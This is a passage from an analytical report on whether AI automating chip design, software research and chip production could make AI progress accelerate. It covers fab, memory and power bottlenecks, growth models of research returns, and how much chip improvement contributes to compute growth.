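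These machines also limit chip size, because they can print at most 858 square millimetres in one exposure. Tom's Hardware estimates from photographs that Jalapeño's main piece of silicon covers about 840 square millimetres. Designers therefore have to join several pieces of silicon to put more computing into one package.

A 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 60 chips the size of Jalapeño. Nvidia's Rubin chips use the same generation of TSMC's technology, so OpenAI and Nvidia compete for the same factory capacity. If TSMC can't make more wafers, each wafer used for Jalapeño is one fewer for other chips, and the world gains only the difference in performance between Jalapeño and those chips. In Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's custom Jalapeno AI inference ASIC is for OpenAI’s internal use*, Ho says that he and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, spent two years touring factories to ask for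 more capacity.

Advanced packaging has been another bottleneck. In TSMC's method, called CoWoS, a layer of silicon with very fine wiring connects the computing chip to the memory beside it. Analysts estimated in late 2025 that TSMC could process about 75,000 CoWoS wafers a month, and expected more than 100,000 by the end of 2026. That would increase capacity by only about a third in a year, although this is fast growth for a factory.

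Memory may be harder to expand. Each Jalapeño package has six stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) totalling 216 GiB, or 72 memory chips at the usual 3 GiB each. A stack measures about 11 by 11 millimetres, according to Tom's Hardware, so the memory uses up to ten times as much silicon as the main computing chip. If AI made the computing chip 10% smaller, the package would still need all 72 memory chips.

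Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in large quantities. Micron told investors in December 2025 that it had already agreed prices and volumes for all the HBM it would produce in 2026, and that its new factory in Idaho would produce its first wafers in mid-2027. An AI company that finishes a chip design early can't get finished chips any sooner if its memory supplier has nothing left to sell.

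### Electric power

Chips can also arrive before there is power to run them. Shan and colleagues write that data-centre power limits OpenAI more than money or floor space does, and that connecting to the grid repeatedly takes longer than making the hardware or constructing the building. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that a data centre takes two to three years to build, while new transmission lines in advanced economies take four to eight.

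Some companies avoid part of the wait by generating power on site. xAI's Colossus 2, which Epoch AI ranked in September 2026 as the largest operating AI data centre at about 946 MW, relies heavily on on-site power. But gas turbine factories have limited output, so a company that avoids waiting for a grid connection may have to wait for turbines instead.

Peddie reports in *OpenAI's Jalapeño* that OpenAI's near-term goal is to deploy 100 MW of Jalapeño systems. Each chip is rated at 700 watts. If cooling, networking and other equipment double the power needed per chip, 100 MW will run about 71,000 chips, which TSMC could cut from about 1,200 wafers if every chip worked. OpenAI and Broadcom's full plan is for 10 GW of custom chips by the end of 2029, according to Tom's Hardware. That is more than ten times the power of Colossus 2, and at the same power per chip it would require about 7 million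 chips and 43 million stacks of memory. The power supply has to grow with every additional chip, even though the chip only has to be designed once.

Better chips can partly make up for slow construction. Dean recalls Google calculating that wide use of an improved speech-recognition system might require twice as many computers in its data centres. Building and powering them would have taken a long time, so Google designed its first AI chip, the TPU, instead. The first version did 30 to 80 times as much work per watt as contemporary processors. Jalapeño's reported lead of 1.5 to 1.9 times over two Nvidia systems is much smaller because those systems already specialise in AI.

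### The age of the fleet

A new chip improves an operator's total compute only as fast as the operator buys it. Dean wrote that AI chips need a working life of at least three years to pay for themselves. Ho told Tom's Hardware that he wouldn't tape out a chip that was only 2% better than the last, because the gain wouldn't justify changing a fleet. Even if AI could produce a slightly better design every week, OpenAI would probably wait until the improvements added up.

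Suppose new chips double in performance every two years, and an operator keeps each chip for four years and replaces a quarter of the fleet each year. The average chip will then perform about 54% as well as the newest one, which puts the fleet nearly two years behind the newest chips. This delays progress without lowering its long-run rate, because the average also doubles every two years.

If the operator instead triples the number of chips each year, most of them will be recent, and the fleet's average performance will be about 77% of the newest chip's. AI companies have been growing quickly, so old chips hold them back less than they would an operator with a stable fleet. This advantage would shrink if power or memory shortages stopped the growth.

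A power shortage can also lead operators to replace chips early. If new chips do twice as much work per watt, an operator can double the output of a 100 MW site without another grid connection. If they do only 2% more, the operator would have to replace the entire fleet to gain the equivalent of 2 MW. Large improvements will therefore spread faster than a fixed replacement schedule suggests, if factories can supply enough chips.

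### Where AI could help the factories

AI could help most where calculation, rather than a physical process, causes the delay, as in computational lithography. The details of a modern circuit are so small that light blurs them during printing, so engineers distort the pattern on the mask to compensate. Calculating these distortions for a complete set of masks can take tens of millions of processor-hours.

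Nvidia's cuLitho software moves the mask calculation to GPUs. Nvidia claimed in 2023 that this made the calculation 40 times faster, so that a mask could be finished overnight instead of in two weeks. Most of that speedup came from faster chips and better code, although Nvidia said that an AI method later doubled the speed again. TSMC began using cuLitho in production in 2024. Saving two weeks shortens a 30-month cycle by less than 2%. The larger benefit may be that engineers have time to compute more elaborate masks, which print more accurately and so produce more working chips.

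Raising the yield, the share of chips that work, increases supply without adding machines. If 60% of the chips on a wafer work and AI helps engineers raise that to 80%, the same factory produces a third more working chips. Software that inspects wafers can also catch a faulty machine sooner. Yield can't exceed 100%, and mature factories are often already so close to that limit that they have little left to gain.

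AI could also shorten the time each wafer spends in the factory, since wafers often wait for a free machine. If a wafer spends two of its four months there waiting, and better scheduling halves that wait, it comes out a month sooner. The other two months consist of deposition, etching, heating and other physical steps, which engineers could shorten only by changing the manufacturing process.

Research into new chipmaking processes has its own delay, because engineers need to make wafers to find out whether a process works. If each round of experiments takes three months and depends on the last, they can run only four rounds a year. AI could choose better experiments, run more of them at once, and use simulation to rule out bad ideas. Engineers can also test a few steps without finishing the whole wafer. When Intel's 10 nanometre process failed to work as planned, it was delayed by three years.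 Nobody has measured how much of such a delay AI could remove.

AI can do less in the near term to speed up the production of lithography machines and power lines, because companies have to make heavy equipment, train workers and obtain permits. Robots that could do this work would let AI help more, but companies would first have to build them.

### How much better can chips get?

AI chips have improved partly by calculating with less precise numbers. Multiplying two numbers whose main digits take up M bits requires about (M + 1)² small adding circuits. Dean gives 576 for standard 32-bit numbers and 64 for bfloat16, the 16-bit format that Google developed for AI. The usual 4-bit format has M = 1, so it needs only 4, or 1/144 as many as 32-bit numbers do. Designers can't repeat such a reduction, because there are hardly any bits left to remove.

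Physics also sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit, which by Landauer's principle is about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules at room temperature. Jalapeño is rated at 13.4 × 10^15 operations per second at 700 watts, or about 5.2 × 10^−14 joules per operation, which is 18 million times that minimum. Ordinary chips can't close most of that gap, because each operation involves many bits and conventional circuits need more than the minimum energy to switch reliably and send signals along wires.

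Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that, with these losses included, conventional chips could reach about 4.7 × 10^15 four-bit operations per joule. Jalapeño's rating works out at 1.9 × 10^13, which leaves room for an improvement of about 250 times, or eight doublings. Conventional chips would reach the limit in about 16 years if efficiency doubled every two years, or in about four if AI cut the doubling time to six months. The estimate combines several poorly known quantities, so the real limit could be several times higher or lower. It also applies only to energy, and chips could keep getting cheaper to make after they stopped getting more efficient.

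Moving data is a more immediate problem than arithmetic. *AI+HW 2035* (Chen, Cong and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI systems now spend more energy moving data than calculating with it. The paper discusses several alternatives to today's designs, all of which have unsolved problems.

| Approach | Possible gain | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Stacking memory and computing circuits on top of each other | Data travels a much shorter distance | Whether engineers can remove the heat and still get a good yield |
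| Computing inside the memory, often with analog signals | Much less data has to move | Noise reduces accuracy, and converting signals to digital form uses energy |
| Photonics, which uses light instead of electric signals | Faster and more efficient links between chips | Links are much closer to wide use than computing with light, which still needs electronics for memory |
| Neuromorphic chips, which imitate the brain's neurons | Very low power when few artificial neurons are active | Today's leading AI models don't suit them well |
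| Quantum processors | Large speedups on some problems, such as simulating molecules | Nobody has shown a practical speedup for running ordinary neural networks |

Chen and colleagues set a goal of making AI training and inference 1,000 times as efficient within ten years. Efficiency would have to double every year, and they expect part of the gain to come from better AI models, not only from hardware. Many of them work for companies that sell or design chips. Of the approaches in the table, stacking and optical links fit most easily into existing factories and software, so they could help soonest. Ho's team left both out of Jalapeño to save time.

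## How strong must the loop be for progress to accelerate?

Progress accelerates if each doubling of a technology takes less time than the one before. In a feedback loop, every doubling adds research capacity but also uses up some of the easier improvements. Modellers express this balance as a number that must exceed 1 for progress to accelerate. They disagree about its value, largely because several of the quantities it depends on have not been measured.

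### Doublings that keep shrinking

Yudkowsky's simplest model, in which chip designers run on the chips they design, is the most explosive version of the loop. Each doubling of speed takes half as long as the last, so with a first doubling of 18 months the total in months is

18 + 9 + 4.5 + 2.25 + … = 36.

The tenth doubling would take about a day.

The model assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of thought. If each one took 2.5 times as much thought as the last, progress would slow down, with successive doublings taking 18, 22.5 and 28 months. The model also assumes that AI does all the work, that every AI designer moves to the newest chips at once, and that nothing except thinking takes time. That last assumption fails by the fourth doubling, which takes 2.25 months in the model, less than the three or four months a wafer spends in the factory.

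Suppose manufacturing adds a fixed 12 months to each generation, and designers must wait for the new chips before starting on the next ones. The doublings then take 30, 21, 16.5 and 14.25 months, and later ones approach 12. Progress speeds up at first, then settles into ordinary exponential growth at one doubling a year.

### The general condition

Let S be the level of a technology, such as calculations per dollar, and let L be the research input, such as the number of researchers. A standard model from the economics of growth is

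dS/dt = L^λ × S^(1−β).

The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If they partly duplicate one another's work, λ is below 1. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. Dividing both sides by S gives

growth rate of S = L^λ ÷ S^β.

Each doubling of L multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, and each doubling of S divides it by 2^β. For growth to stay steady, S must therefore double λ/β times for every doubling of L. The ratio λ/β is called the returns to research, r. Economists can estimate it by dividing the past growth rate of a technology by the growth rate of the research behind it. When research grows exponentially, cumulative research doubles as often as L does, so r is also the number of times the technology doubles each time cumulative research doubles.

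If AI does the research, and L grows in proportion to S, then S can replace L in the formula:

growth rate of S = S^(λ−β).

The growth rate rises with S only if λ is greater than β, which means that r is greater than 1. Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. With β set to 1 and a first doubling of 12 months, the results are:

| λ (equal to r here) | First three doublings, in months | Time for ten doublings | Eleventh doubling |
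|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 12, 10.4, 9.1 | 5.8 years | 3 months |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12 | 10 years | 12 months |
| 0.8 | 12, 13.8, 15.8 | 20 years | 4 years |

If r is only slightly above 1, the acceleration is hard to recognize at first. In the top row, progress speeds up by about a third after three doublings, which a larger research budget could also explain.

Two technologies with the same r can also accelerate at different rates. A λ of 1.2 is unrealistic, because doubling the researchers would more than double the pace. A λ of 0.6 with a β of 0.5 gives the same r, but successive doublings then take 12, 11.2 and 10.4 months. Yudkowsky's series corresponds to a λ of 1 and a β of 0, which means that improvements never get harder and r is infinite.

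AI may also supply only part of what research needs. Suppose that each doubling of S multiplies the total research input by 2^θ, where θ is below 1. The condition for acceleration then becomes θ × r > 1. A technology with an r of 5 would need a θ above 0.2, while one with an r of 1.2 would need a θ above 0.83.

### Forethought's estimates for chips and software

In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, published by Forethought, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimated r for better chips, better software and larger chip production. They call it a rough research note and warn that they are less confident in its methods and conclusions.

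| Step | r after the step |
|---|---|
| Compare recent gains in calculations per dollar with the growth of all research inputs | About 5 |
| Count only human thinking, assumed to be 60% of those inputs | About 3 |
| Add the benefit of training more capable AI on the better chips | About 6 |
| Allow for r falling as the easy improvements run out | About 4 |
| Defer to experts who think today's chip technology is near its limits | No figure, but "comfortably above 1" |

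The starting value is consistent with the long history of Moore's law, since chip density doubled about five times for each doubling of research effort, as measured by Bloom and colleagues. Density and price-performance are different measures, but both improved much faster than research effort grew.

The 60% step is needed because AI can supply thought but not laboratories or test wafers. If the true share were 30%, the final estimate of r would be 2 instead of 4, and r would fall below 1 only if the share were below 15%. A more serious problem is that the share may not stay constant. Multiplying by 0.6 is correct only if thought can replace equipment fairly easily. Suppose instead that the two are complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. After research labour grows tenfold with equipment fixed, another 1% of labour adds only 0.13% to research instead of 0.6%. The estimate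 of r then drops from 4 to about 0.9, and acceleration stops until someone builds more laboratories.

The step from 3 to 6 assumes that better hardware helps in two ways. A developer whose chips are twice as good can run twice as many copies of an AI and can also train a more capable one. Davidson had estimated that doubling the size of a training run makes each unit of compute used to run the AI two to four times as productive, and the note uses the lower figure. Leaving out the training benefit would halve the result to 2, which is still above 1.

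No calculation supports the cut from 6 to 4, and no figure is given for the allowance for physical limits. Davidson and colleagues think there is roughly a 65% chance that the chip-technology loop alone would sustain accelerating progress. The remaining 35% implies that they take seriously the possibility that their central guess of 4 is at least four times too high.

The software estimate is much closer to the threshold. The note starts from Epoch AI's estimates of r: about 1.4 for the efficiency of training image-recognition networks, 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard type of optimisation problem) and 3.5 for a group labelled "problem solvers". These figures cover only doing the same task with less compute. Allowing for more capable AI raises the estimate, and allowing for the limited compute available for experiments lowers it. The note takes its central value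 of 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, from a study by Davidson and Thomas Houlden.

Progress slows at the low end of that range and accelerates at the high end. If λ is 1 and the first doubling takes 12 months, the next takes 34 months when r is 0.4, 10.7 months when r is 1.2 and 7.3 months when r is 3.6. Davidson and colleagues put the chance of acceleration from software alone at about 50%.

They also cite a narrower range of 0.5 to 2 from Forethought's earlier report on automated AI research. Forethought concluded that AI software was probably improving faster than the research effort behind it was growing, so r is probably above 1. It added that the first AI able to take over all of AI development might produce far more advanced systems within months. But Forethought measured research effort by the number of human researchers in the field. If research compute grew faster than the workforce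 and contributed much of the progress, r would be lower than this method suggests.

For chip production, Davidson and colleagues imagine robots that can build chip factories and more robots. Twice as many robots can build twice as many new ones, so r starts at 1, and any improvement in robot design raises it further. Scarce raw materials could lower it, but in the past innovation has more than made up for scarcity. They compare this with human population, which took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million and 40 years to double from 3.2 to 6.4 billion. They think the chip-production loop has about an 80% chance of sustaining acceleration, the highest of any loop, but it is also the furthest from operating because the robots it requires do not yet exist.

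All three percentages apply only if AI has already taken over the relevant work, and they leave out regulation and other human obstacles. According to the note, r should eventually fall below 1 in every loop as technology approaches physical limits.

### Why the returns add up when loops combine

The number of AI researchers that a laboratory can run depends on its compute multiplied by the efficiency of its software. Suppose that each doubling of cumulative research doubles software efficiency 0.6 times and chip performance 0.7 times. Better software alone then multiplies the AI workforce by 2^0.6, or about 1.5, and better chips alone multiply it by 2^0.7, or about 1.6. Together they multiply it by 2^(0.6 + 0.7), or about 2.5. Progress accelerates only if the workforce more than doubles each time cumulative research doubles, so the two loops could sustain acceleration together but not separately.

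Davidson and colleagues estimate a 75% chance of acceleration from software and chip technology combined, and a 90% chance when chip production is included. These estimates assume that research on chips and research on software grow at the same rate, and that operators use the better chips.

If the three loops were independent, there would be about an 83% chance that at least one of the software and chip technology loops had an r above 1, and about a 97% chance that at least one of all three did. The chances that the r values summed to more than 1 would be even higher. The note's figures are lower because the loops could fail for the same reasons. Both chip loops would weaken if extra compute stopped making AI more capable, and all three loops would weaken if experiments were such a bottleneck that more intelligence did little for research.

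*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) develops the mathematics behind the addition rule. Its model allows research in one sector to help another and includes an economic loop in which higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and only 5% automation elsewhere led to infinite growth within six years. Shortages of other inputs did not prevent this if AI took over new tasks fast enough. The simulation starts with software research already fully automated, so the six-year figure is not a forecast from today.

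### Following the arrows

Cunningham and colleagues draw AI progress as a directed graph, with arrows from each quantity to those it helps produce. Each arrow's strength is an elasticity, the percentage change in the output when the input rises by 1%. They define self-sustaining acceleration as a growth rate that keeps rising while outside inputs, such as human labour and training compute, stay fixed.

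The basic graph contains algorithmic efficiency (A), AI capabilities (C) and the rate at which researchers improve algorithms. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds further improvements. A separate arrow runs from existing algorithms to new ones, because past discoveries can make the next ones easier or harder.

The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it, and the strengths of separate loops add up. Suppose that 1% better algorithms raise capabilities by 2%, and 1% more capability speeds up improvement by 0.3%. The loop through AI then has a strength of 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. If the direct effect of old algorithms on new ones adds 0.2, the total is 0.8, and growth fades unless outside inputs keep rising. If 1% more capability instead speeds up improvement by 0.5%, the total is 1.2, and growth accelerates.

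One weak arrow can hold back a whole loop because the arrows' elasticities multiply. The arrow from AI capabilities to better algorithms weakens if people still have to do part of the research, or if there isn't enough compute to run the AI researchers or their experiments. The arrow from algorithms to capabilities weakens if there is too little good training data, or if new methods need more training compute than developers have.

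Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to speed up some parts of model training much more than others, which could produce a growth spurt instead of lasting acceleration. By Amdahl's law, the parts that AI can't improve take up a growing share of the total as the others become more efficient, so the loop weakens unless AI learns to improve those parts too. Parts with limited room for improvement, such as kernels, also stop contributing as they near that limit.

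The graph also separates narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter for the rest of the economy. Only the narrow capabilities are part of the loop. AI could therefore get better faster and faster at tasks that a computer can check quickly, such as optimising code, while improving at most other work at the old pace. A narrow system might still discover a general method, such as a way to learn from far fewer examples, that quickly improved its broad capabilities too.

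### Is today's feedback strong enough?

To put numbers into the graph, Cunningham and colleagues combine research labour, experiments and AI assistance into a single quantity, research effort. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration then has three factors:

returns to research × response of research effort to AI capabilities × response of capabilities to algorithms > 1.

The returns to research are r, and the product of the other two factors is θ, the share of each improvement that comes back as research effort.

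They set r to 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which builds on Ho and colleagues' common scale for benchmarks. Doubling training compute raises a model's score by about 4.5 points, and they assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency does the same. In the units of the formula, this makes the response of capabilities to algorithms 6.5. The threshold is therefore 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, meaning one extra ECI point would have to raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would reach the threshold if switching to 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

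The actual gain seems to be smaller. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In a later Anthropic survey, engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point. To reach the threshold, the engineers would have had to become more than nine times as productive.

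The 9% is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely an overestimate. It also describes engineers' work, and research needs experiments as well. If labour accounts for a third of research effort, making labour four times as productive raises total research effort by a factor of about 1.6, or 3% a point. The survey also came out with the release of a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, so the fourfold gain and the 16 points don't describe exactly the same step.

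The threshold is just as uncertain. The table recalculates it with other growth rates.

| Algorithmic efficiency grows | Research inputs grow | r | Gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× a year (the paper's choice) | 3× a year (the paper's choice) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3× a year | 5× a year | 0.7 | 23% |
| 6× a year | 3× a year | 1.6 | 9.4% |
| 10× a year | 3× a year | 2.1 | 7.3% |

Changing one input can therefore reverse the paper's conclusion. Ho and colleagues' 6× estimate puts the threshold almost exactly at the survey's 9%, and the 10× estimate, which the paper also cites, puts it lower. But research inputs may be growing faster than threefold now that laboratories spend so much more compute on AI coding, and faster growth would raise the threshold. The threshold would also rise if many new algorithms work well only with more training compute, because better algorithms would then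 improve capabilities less on fixed hardware.

Another way to check is to look at AI labour's share of research spending. The paper cites work implying that one extra ECI point is worth 15–30% more AI labour of the old quality. If AI labour makes up 10% of research spending, a point adds only 1.5–3% to research effort. Even if a point is worth 30% more AI labour, that labour would need to make up about half of research spending to reach the 15% threshold, and no laboratory publishes its actual share.

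Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration but is getting stronger. Anthropic compared research decisions made by people and by Claude. Mythos Preview did better than people 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for 2025 models. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 also helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

This change could have happened even with an average gain of 9% per point. If the first eight of the 16 points had each raised productivity by 1%, the last eight would each have had to raise it by about 18% to reach the same fourfold total. The gain per point from the newest models would then already exceed the 15% threshold. Nobody knows whether the gains were that uneven, but surveys after each new release could show this.

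### What delay changes

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, describes the loop with a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for the spread of a disease:

R = χ × a ÷ σ.

The recursive gain, a, is how much a small step in AI capability could raise research productivity. The operational closure, χ, is the fraction of that gain that survives testing and reaches the next AI system. The hardening rate, σ, is how much harder the same step makes further progress. Suppose a step could raise research productivity by 30%, half of that gain survives, and the step makes further progress 10% harder. The ratio R = χa/σ is then 0.5 × 30 ÷ 10, or 1.5, so each improvement leads to a larger one.

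This is nearly the same condition as before. If capability is the logarithm of S, then σ is β and χ × a is λ, so R equals r. Burtsev adds the delay, τ, between an improvement in AI and its return as faster research. Let v be the current speed of progress and q the rate at which a small lead grows. Then

q + vσ = v × χa × e^(−qτ).

When a lead neither grows nor fades, q is 0. The last factor is then 1 for any delay, so the equation reduces to σ = χa. Delay therefore doesn't affect whether the loop amplifies improvements. Raising v doesn't either, so a laboratory with a huge budget can progress quickly even if the loop doesn't amplify its improvements.

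Delay limits how fast the amplification goes. However quickly researchers work, q can't exceed ln(R) ÷ τ. With an R of 1.5 and a delay of six months, which is plausible for software, a lead takes at least 10 months to double. With the same R, but improvements that have to return through new chips after 30 months, as in Jalapeño's calendar, the minimum is 51 months, about five times as long.

Burtsev then simulated a technology with a fixed upper limit. He placed AGI halfway to the limit and superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, four-fifths of the way. He set the delay to six months and, based on expert surveys, assumed that AGI would arrive in 24 years without feedback.

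| Recursive gain (a) | Highest R | Years to AGI | Further years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | – | 24 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

A loop can matter a great deal even if R never reaches 1. A gain of 0.5 never brings R near 1, but it still makes superintelligence arrive about 22 years sooner. In every run where R exceeds 1, it falls back below 1 near the limit, unless a new kind of technology raises the limit.

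Burtsev presents these runs as illustrations, since no data yet establish the gain, the closure or the hardening rate. The largest savings also depend heavily on the slow baseline. Without feedback, superintelligence takes another 72 years because the simulation assumes that progress slows with the square of the remaining distance to the limit. If progress slowed less sharply, feedback would save fewer years.

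Improvements can also circulate between organisations. If two laboratories each have an internal R of 0.7, and each also passes on improvements equivalent to 0.4 to the other, their combined R is 1.1, even though neither could sustain amplification alone. The hardware loop is similar, because AI developers, chip designers and manufacturers are usually separate companies that depend on one another's progress.

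### More researchers than the work can use

The usual estimates of r come from periods when research teams grew gradually. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that these estimates may not hold when AI suddenly supplies vast numbers of researchers. A robot factory can't double its productivity in ten minutes, however many engineers it hires, because they have to find, install and test each improvement before they can build on it.

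Trammell therefore adds "parallelization technology", the tools and methods that let many researchers divide their work and combine the results. Progress is limited by the number of researchers or by the number who can usefully work at once (P), whichever is smaller. The formula above then uses the smaller of L and P in place of L.

If P grows at least as fast as the supply of AI researchers, the usual condition still applies. If P is the limit and grows as S^p, with p below 1, the condition becomes p × r > 1. Software with an r of 1.2 would need a p above 0.83, while chip technology with an r of 4 would need a p above only 0.25. When p × r is above 1 but p is below 1, progress still accelerates, but more slowly. If p × r equals 1, automation can speed up growth but can't keep it accelerating.

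AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, since they can start with identical knowledge and share their records directly. Trammell expects this to produce a large one-time jump in P. But many calculations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones. More chips let a laboratory run more experiments at once, but only faster chips or better methods can shorten each experiment. A chip that runs twice as fast can therefore help research more than two chips at the old speed.

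Nobody has measured how quickly P grows. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time, to find the group size at which extra agents mostly repeat one another's work.

### Where the models disagree

Forethought's even odds for software and the finding that today's feedback is too weak apply to different stages of automation. Davidson and colleagues ask what happens once AI does all the research, while Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much AI's partial help contributes today. If AI labour made up all research spending, Cunningham and colleagues' figures would give a loop strength between about 1 and 2, well within Forethought's range. If it made up half, the strength would be between 0.5 and 1. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how much of AI research will still consist of experiments and human work.

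The models differ more deeply in how they treat chips. Cunningham and colleagues hold compute fixed in their calibration and leave a separate hardware research sector to future work. Burtsev's simulations treat physical compute as a limit on which AI systems companies can run, and that limit doesn't change R. Only Forethought's note and the 2026 paper on innovation networks let AI improve the chips it then runs on.

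Including chips could change the answer considerably. The 9% from Anthropic's survey is a little under 60% of the 15% threshold, so the software loop would have a strength of almost 0.6. By the addition rule, the chip loop would have to supply the remaining 0.4 or so. If r for chip technology really is 4, a θ of about 0.11 would be enough, which means each doubling of AI's effective research capacity would need to raise research effort on chips by only 8%. This helps explain how 5% automation outside software can matter so much in the simulation by Davidson, Halperin and their co-authors. If r for chips were 1.5, research effort would need to rise by about 22% per doubling.

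Crossing the threshold in this way could go unnoticed for a long time. With an R of 1.1, a lead would take at least 18 years to double if it returned only through new chips every 30 months, but less than four years if it returned through software every six months.

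## How much would the hardware loop change the pace of AI progress?

Even a loop strong enough to sustain acceleration might change the pace of AI progress very little at first, because better chips are only one reason AI developers have more compute each year. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The cost of training them rises 3.5-fold a year, while AI chips have delivered about 49% more performance per dollar each year since 2023. Together, those two rates would increase compute about 5.2-fold a year, so they account for roughly all of the growth, and most of it comes from higher spending.

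### Where the compute comes from

The factors behind compute growth multiply together, so logarithms give a fair way to divide the credit among them. If a company doubles its number of chips while chips double in speed, its compute quadruples and each factor gets half the credit. Epoch AI applied this method to the largest training runs since 2018.

| Source of growth | Growth per year | Share of the total |
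|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69× | 40% |
| Longer training runs | 1.53× | 33% |
| Faster chips | 1.41× | 27% |

The three rates multiply to about 3.6, a little less than the 4.2 that Epoch AI measured directly, because details are missing for some models.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) examines the machines instead of the training runs. In its dataset of about 500 AI supercomputers, the performance of the leading ones grew 2.5-fold a year between 2019 and 2025. The number of chips and the performance per chip each grew 1.6-fold a year. Hardware costs rose 1.9-fold a year, so a dollar bought about 1.3 times as much performance as the year before. The dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI computing capacity, but it includes many of the largest systems.

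Longer training runs can't keep adding to the growth in training compute. If a three-month run becomes 1.53 times as long each year, it will last a full year in a little over three years. In *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, Epoch AI considers anything longer unlikely under current conditions. Without longer runs, the other two sources of growth multiply compute by 2.4 a year, and the share due to faster chips rises from 27% to about 40%.

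Performance per dollar matters more to the hardware loop than speed, because faster chips also tend to cost more. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300 has roughly 200 times the performance of the company's 2016 P100 chip at 5.5 times the price, which makes its performance per dollar about 37 times as high.

### What faster chip progress would add

Suppose that training compute grows fivefold a year, with better price-performance supplying a factor of 1.35 and higher spending the other 3.7. The 1.35 is close to the rate implied by Pilz and colleagues' data and to the bottom of Epoch AI's range for recent years, which is 36–66%. If AI doubled the rate of chip improvement, price-performance would grow by 1.35², or 1.82, each year. Compute would then grow 5 × 1.35 = 6.75 times a year. In logarithmic terms, that is 19% faster:

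ln 6.75 ÷ ln 5 = 1.19.

With Epoch AI's central figure of 49% a year, the same change would make compute grow 25% faster.

The effect is much larger if spending slows. The last column of the table below shows how much sooner a developer would have 1,000 times today's training compute. This assumes the faster improvement begins to reach data centres after 30 months, about the time Jalapeño should take.

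| Spending per year | Compute per year | Share due to chips | Compute per year if chips improve twice as fast | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7× | 5× | 19% | 6.75× | 3 months |
| 2× | 2.7× | 30% | 3.6× | 1 year |
| 1.25× | 1.7× | 57% | 2.3× | 4 years |
| No growth | 1.35× | 100% | 1.8× | 10 years |

The hardware loop therefore matters most when AI investment has levelled off. But the bottom row is optimistic, because if spending doesn't grow, the whole thousandfold gain has to come from better chips, and Forethought expects only about a hundredfold more from the current type of chip.

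If electricity rather than money limits compute, the relevant measure is performance per watt, not price-performance. Pilz and colleagues found that performance per watt improved 1.34-fold a year while the power used by leading systems doubled every year. At those rates, better chips would supply about 30% of the growth in compute, and all of it if the power supply stopped growing.

Compute would keep growing after spending leveled off. Suppose a company had been buying 2.5 times as much compute each year, and then its budget stopped growing. If it kept its old chips and new ones improved 1.35-fold a year, its total compute would still grow 1.8-fold in the first year and 1.6-fold in the second, because its earlier purchases were so much smaller.

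Training compute is also only part of AI progress. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimates that training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, with a further factor of 3 from better training algorithms and another 3 from improvements made after the main training phase, such as teaching models to use tools. Together, these multiply to about 40-fold a year. Price-performance grows 1.35-fold a year, which accounts for only 8% of the total on a logarithmic scale, so doubling its growth rate would speed up the total by 8%. That figure is probably too low, since the factor for improvements after the main training phase is an informal estimate by Anthropic, and experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that many algorithmic gains depend on larger training runs.

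### Software first, hardware later

By the same figures, doubling the rate of progress in training algorithms would add nearly four times as much to the pace of AI progress as doubling the rate of chip progress. Forethought also expects AI to take over software research first, because the work is entirely virtual and AI developers have direct access to their own data and ways of working. Chip research would come later, because its experiments have to happen in the physical world and most chip researchers work at other companies. Experienced engineers there pass much of their knowledge to junior ones without it appearing in any dataset. Chip production would come last because it needs robots.

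The software loop also has shorter delays. Forethought estimates that its main delay, training a new leading model, is about three months. So even if AI took over software and chip research on the same day, the software loop could repeat several times before the first new chips arrived.

Forethought describes three scenarios that it finds fairly plausible, and the hardware loop plays a different part in each.

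| Scenario | Software loop | Hardware loops |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual | Too weak to cause acceleration, even with better chip technology | With automated chip production as well, progress starts at about the pace of 2020–2024 and slowly accelerates until doublings take months or less |
| Bumpy | Causes a rapid explosion that slows after a gain of about 1,000-fold | Start slowly afterwards, but eventually become very fast |
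| Rapid | Produces a gain of a million-fold or more within months | Start quickly, because advanced AI has already shortened the delays in chipmaking |

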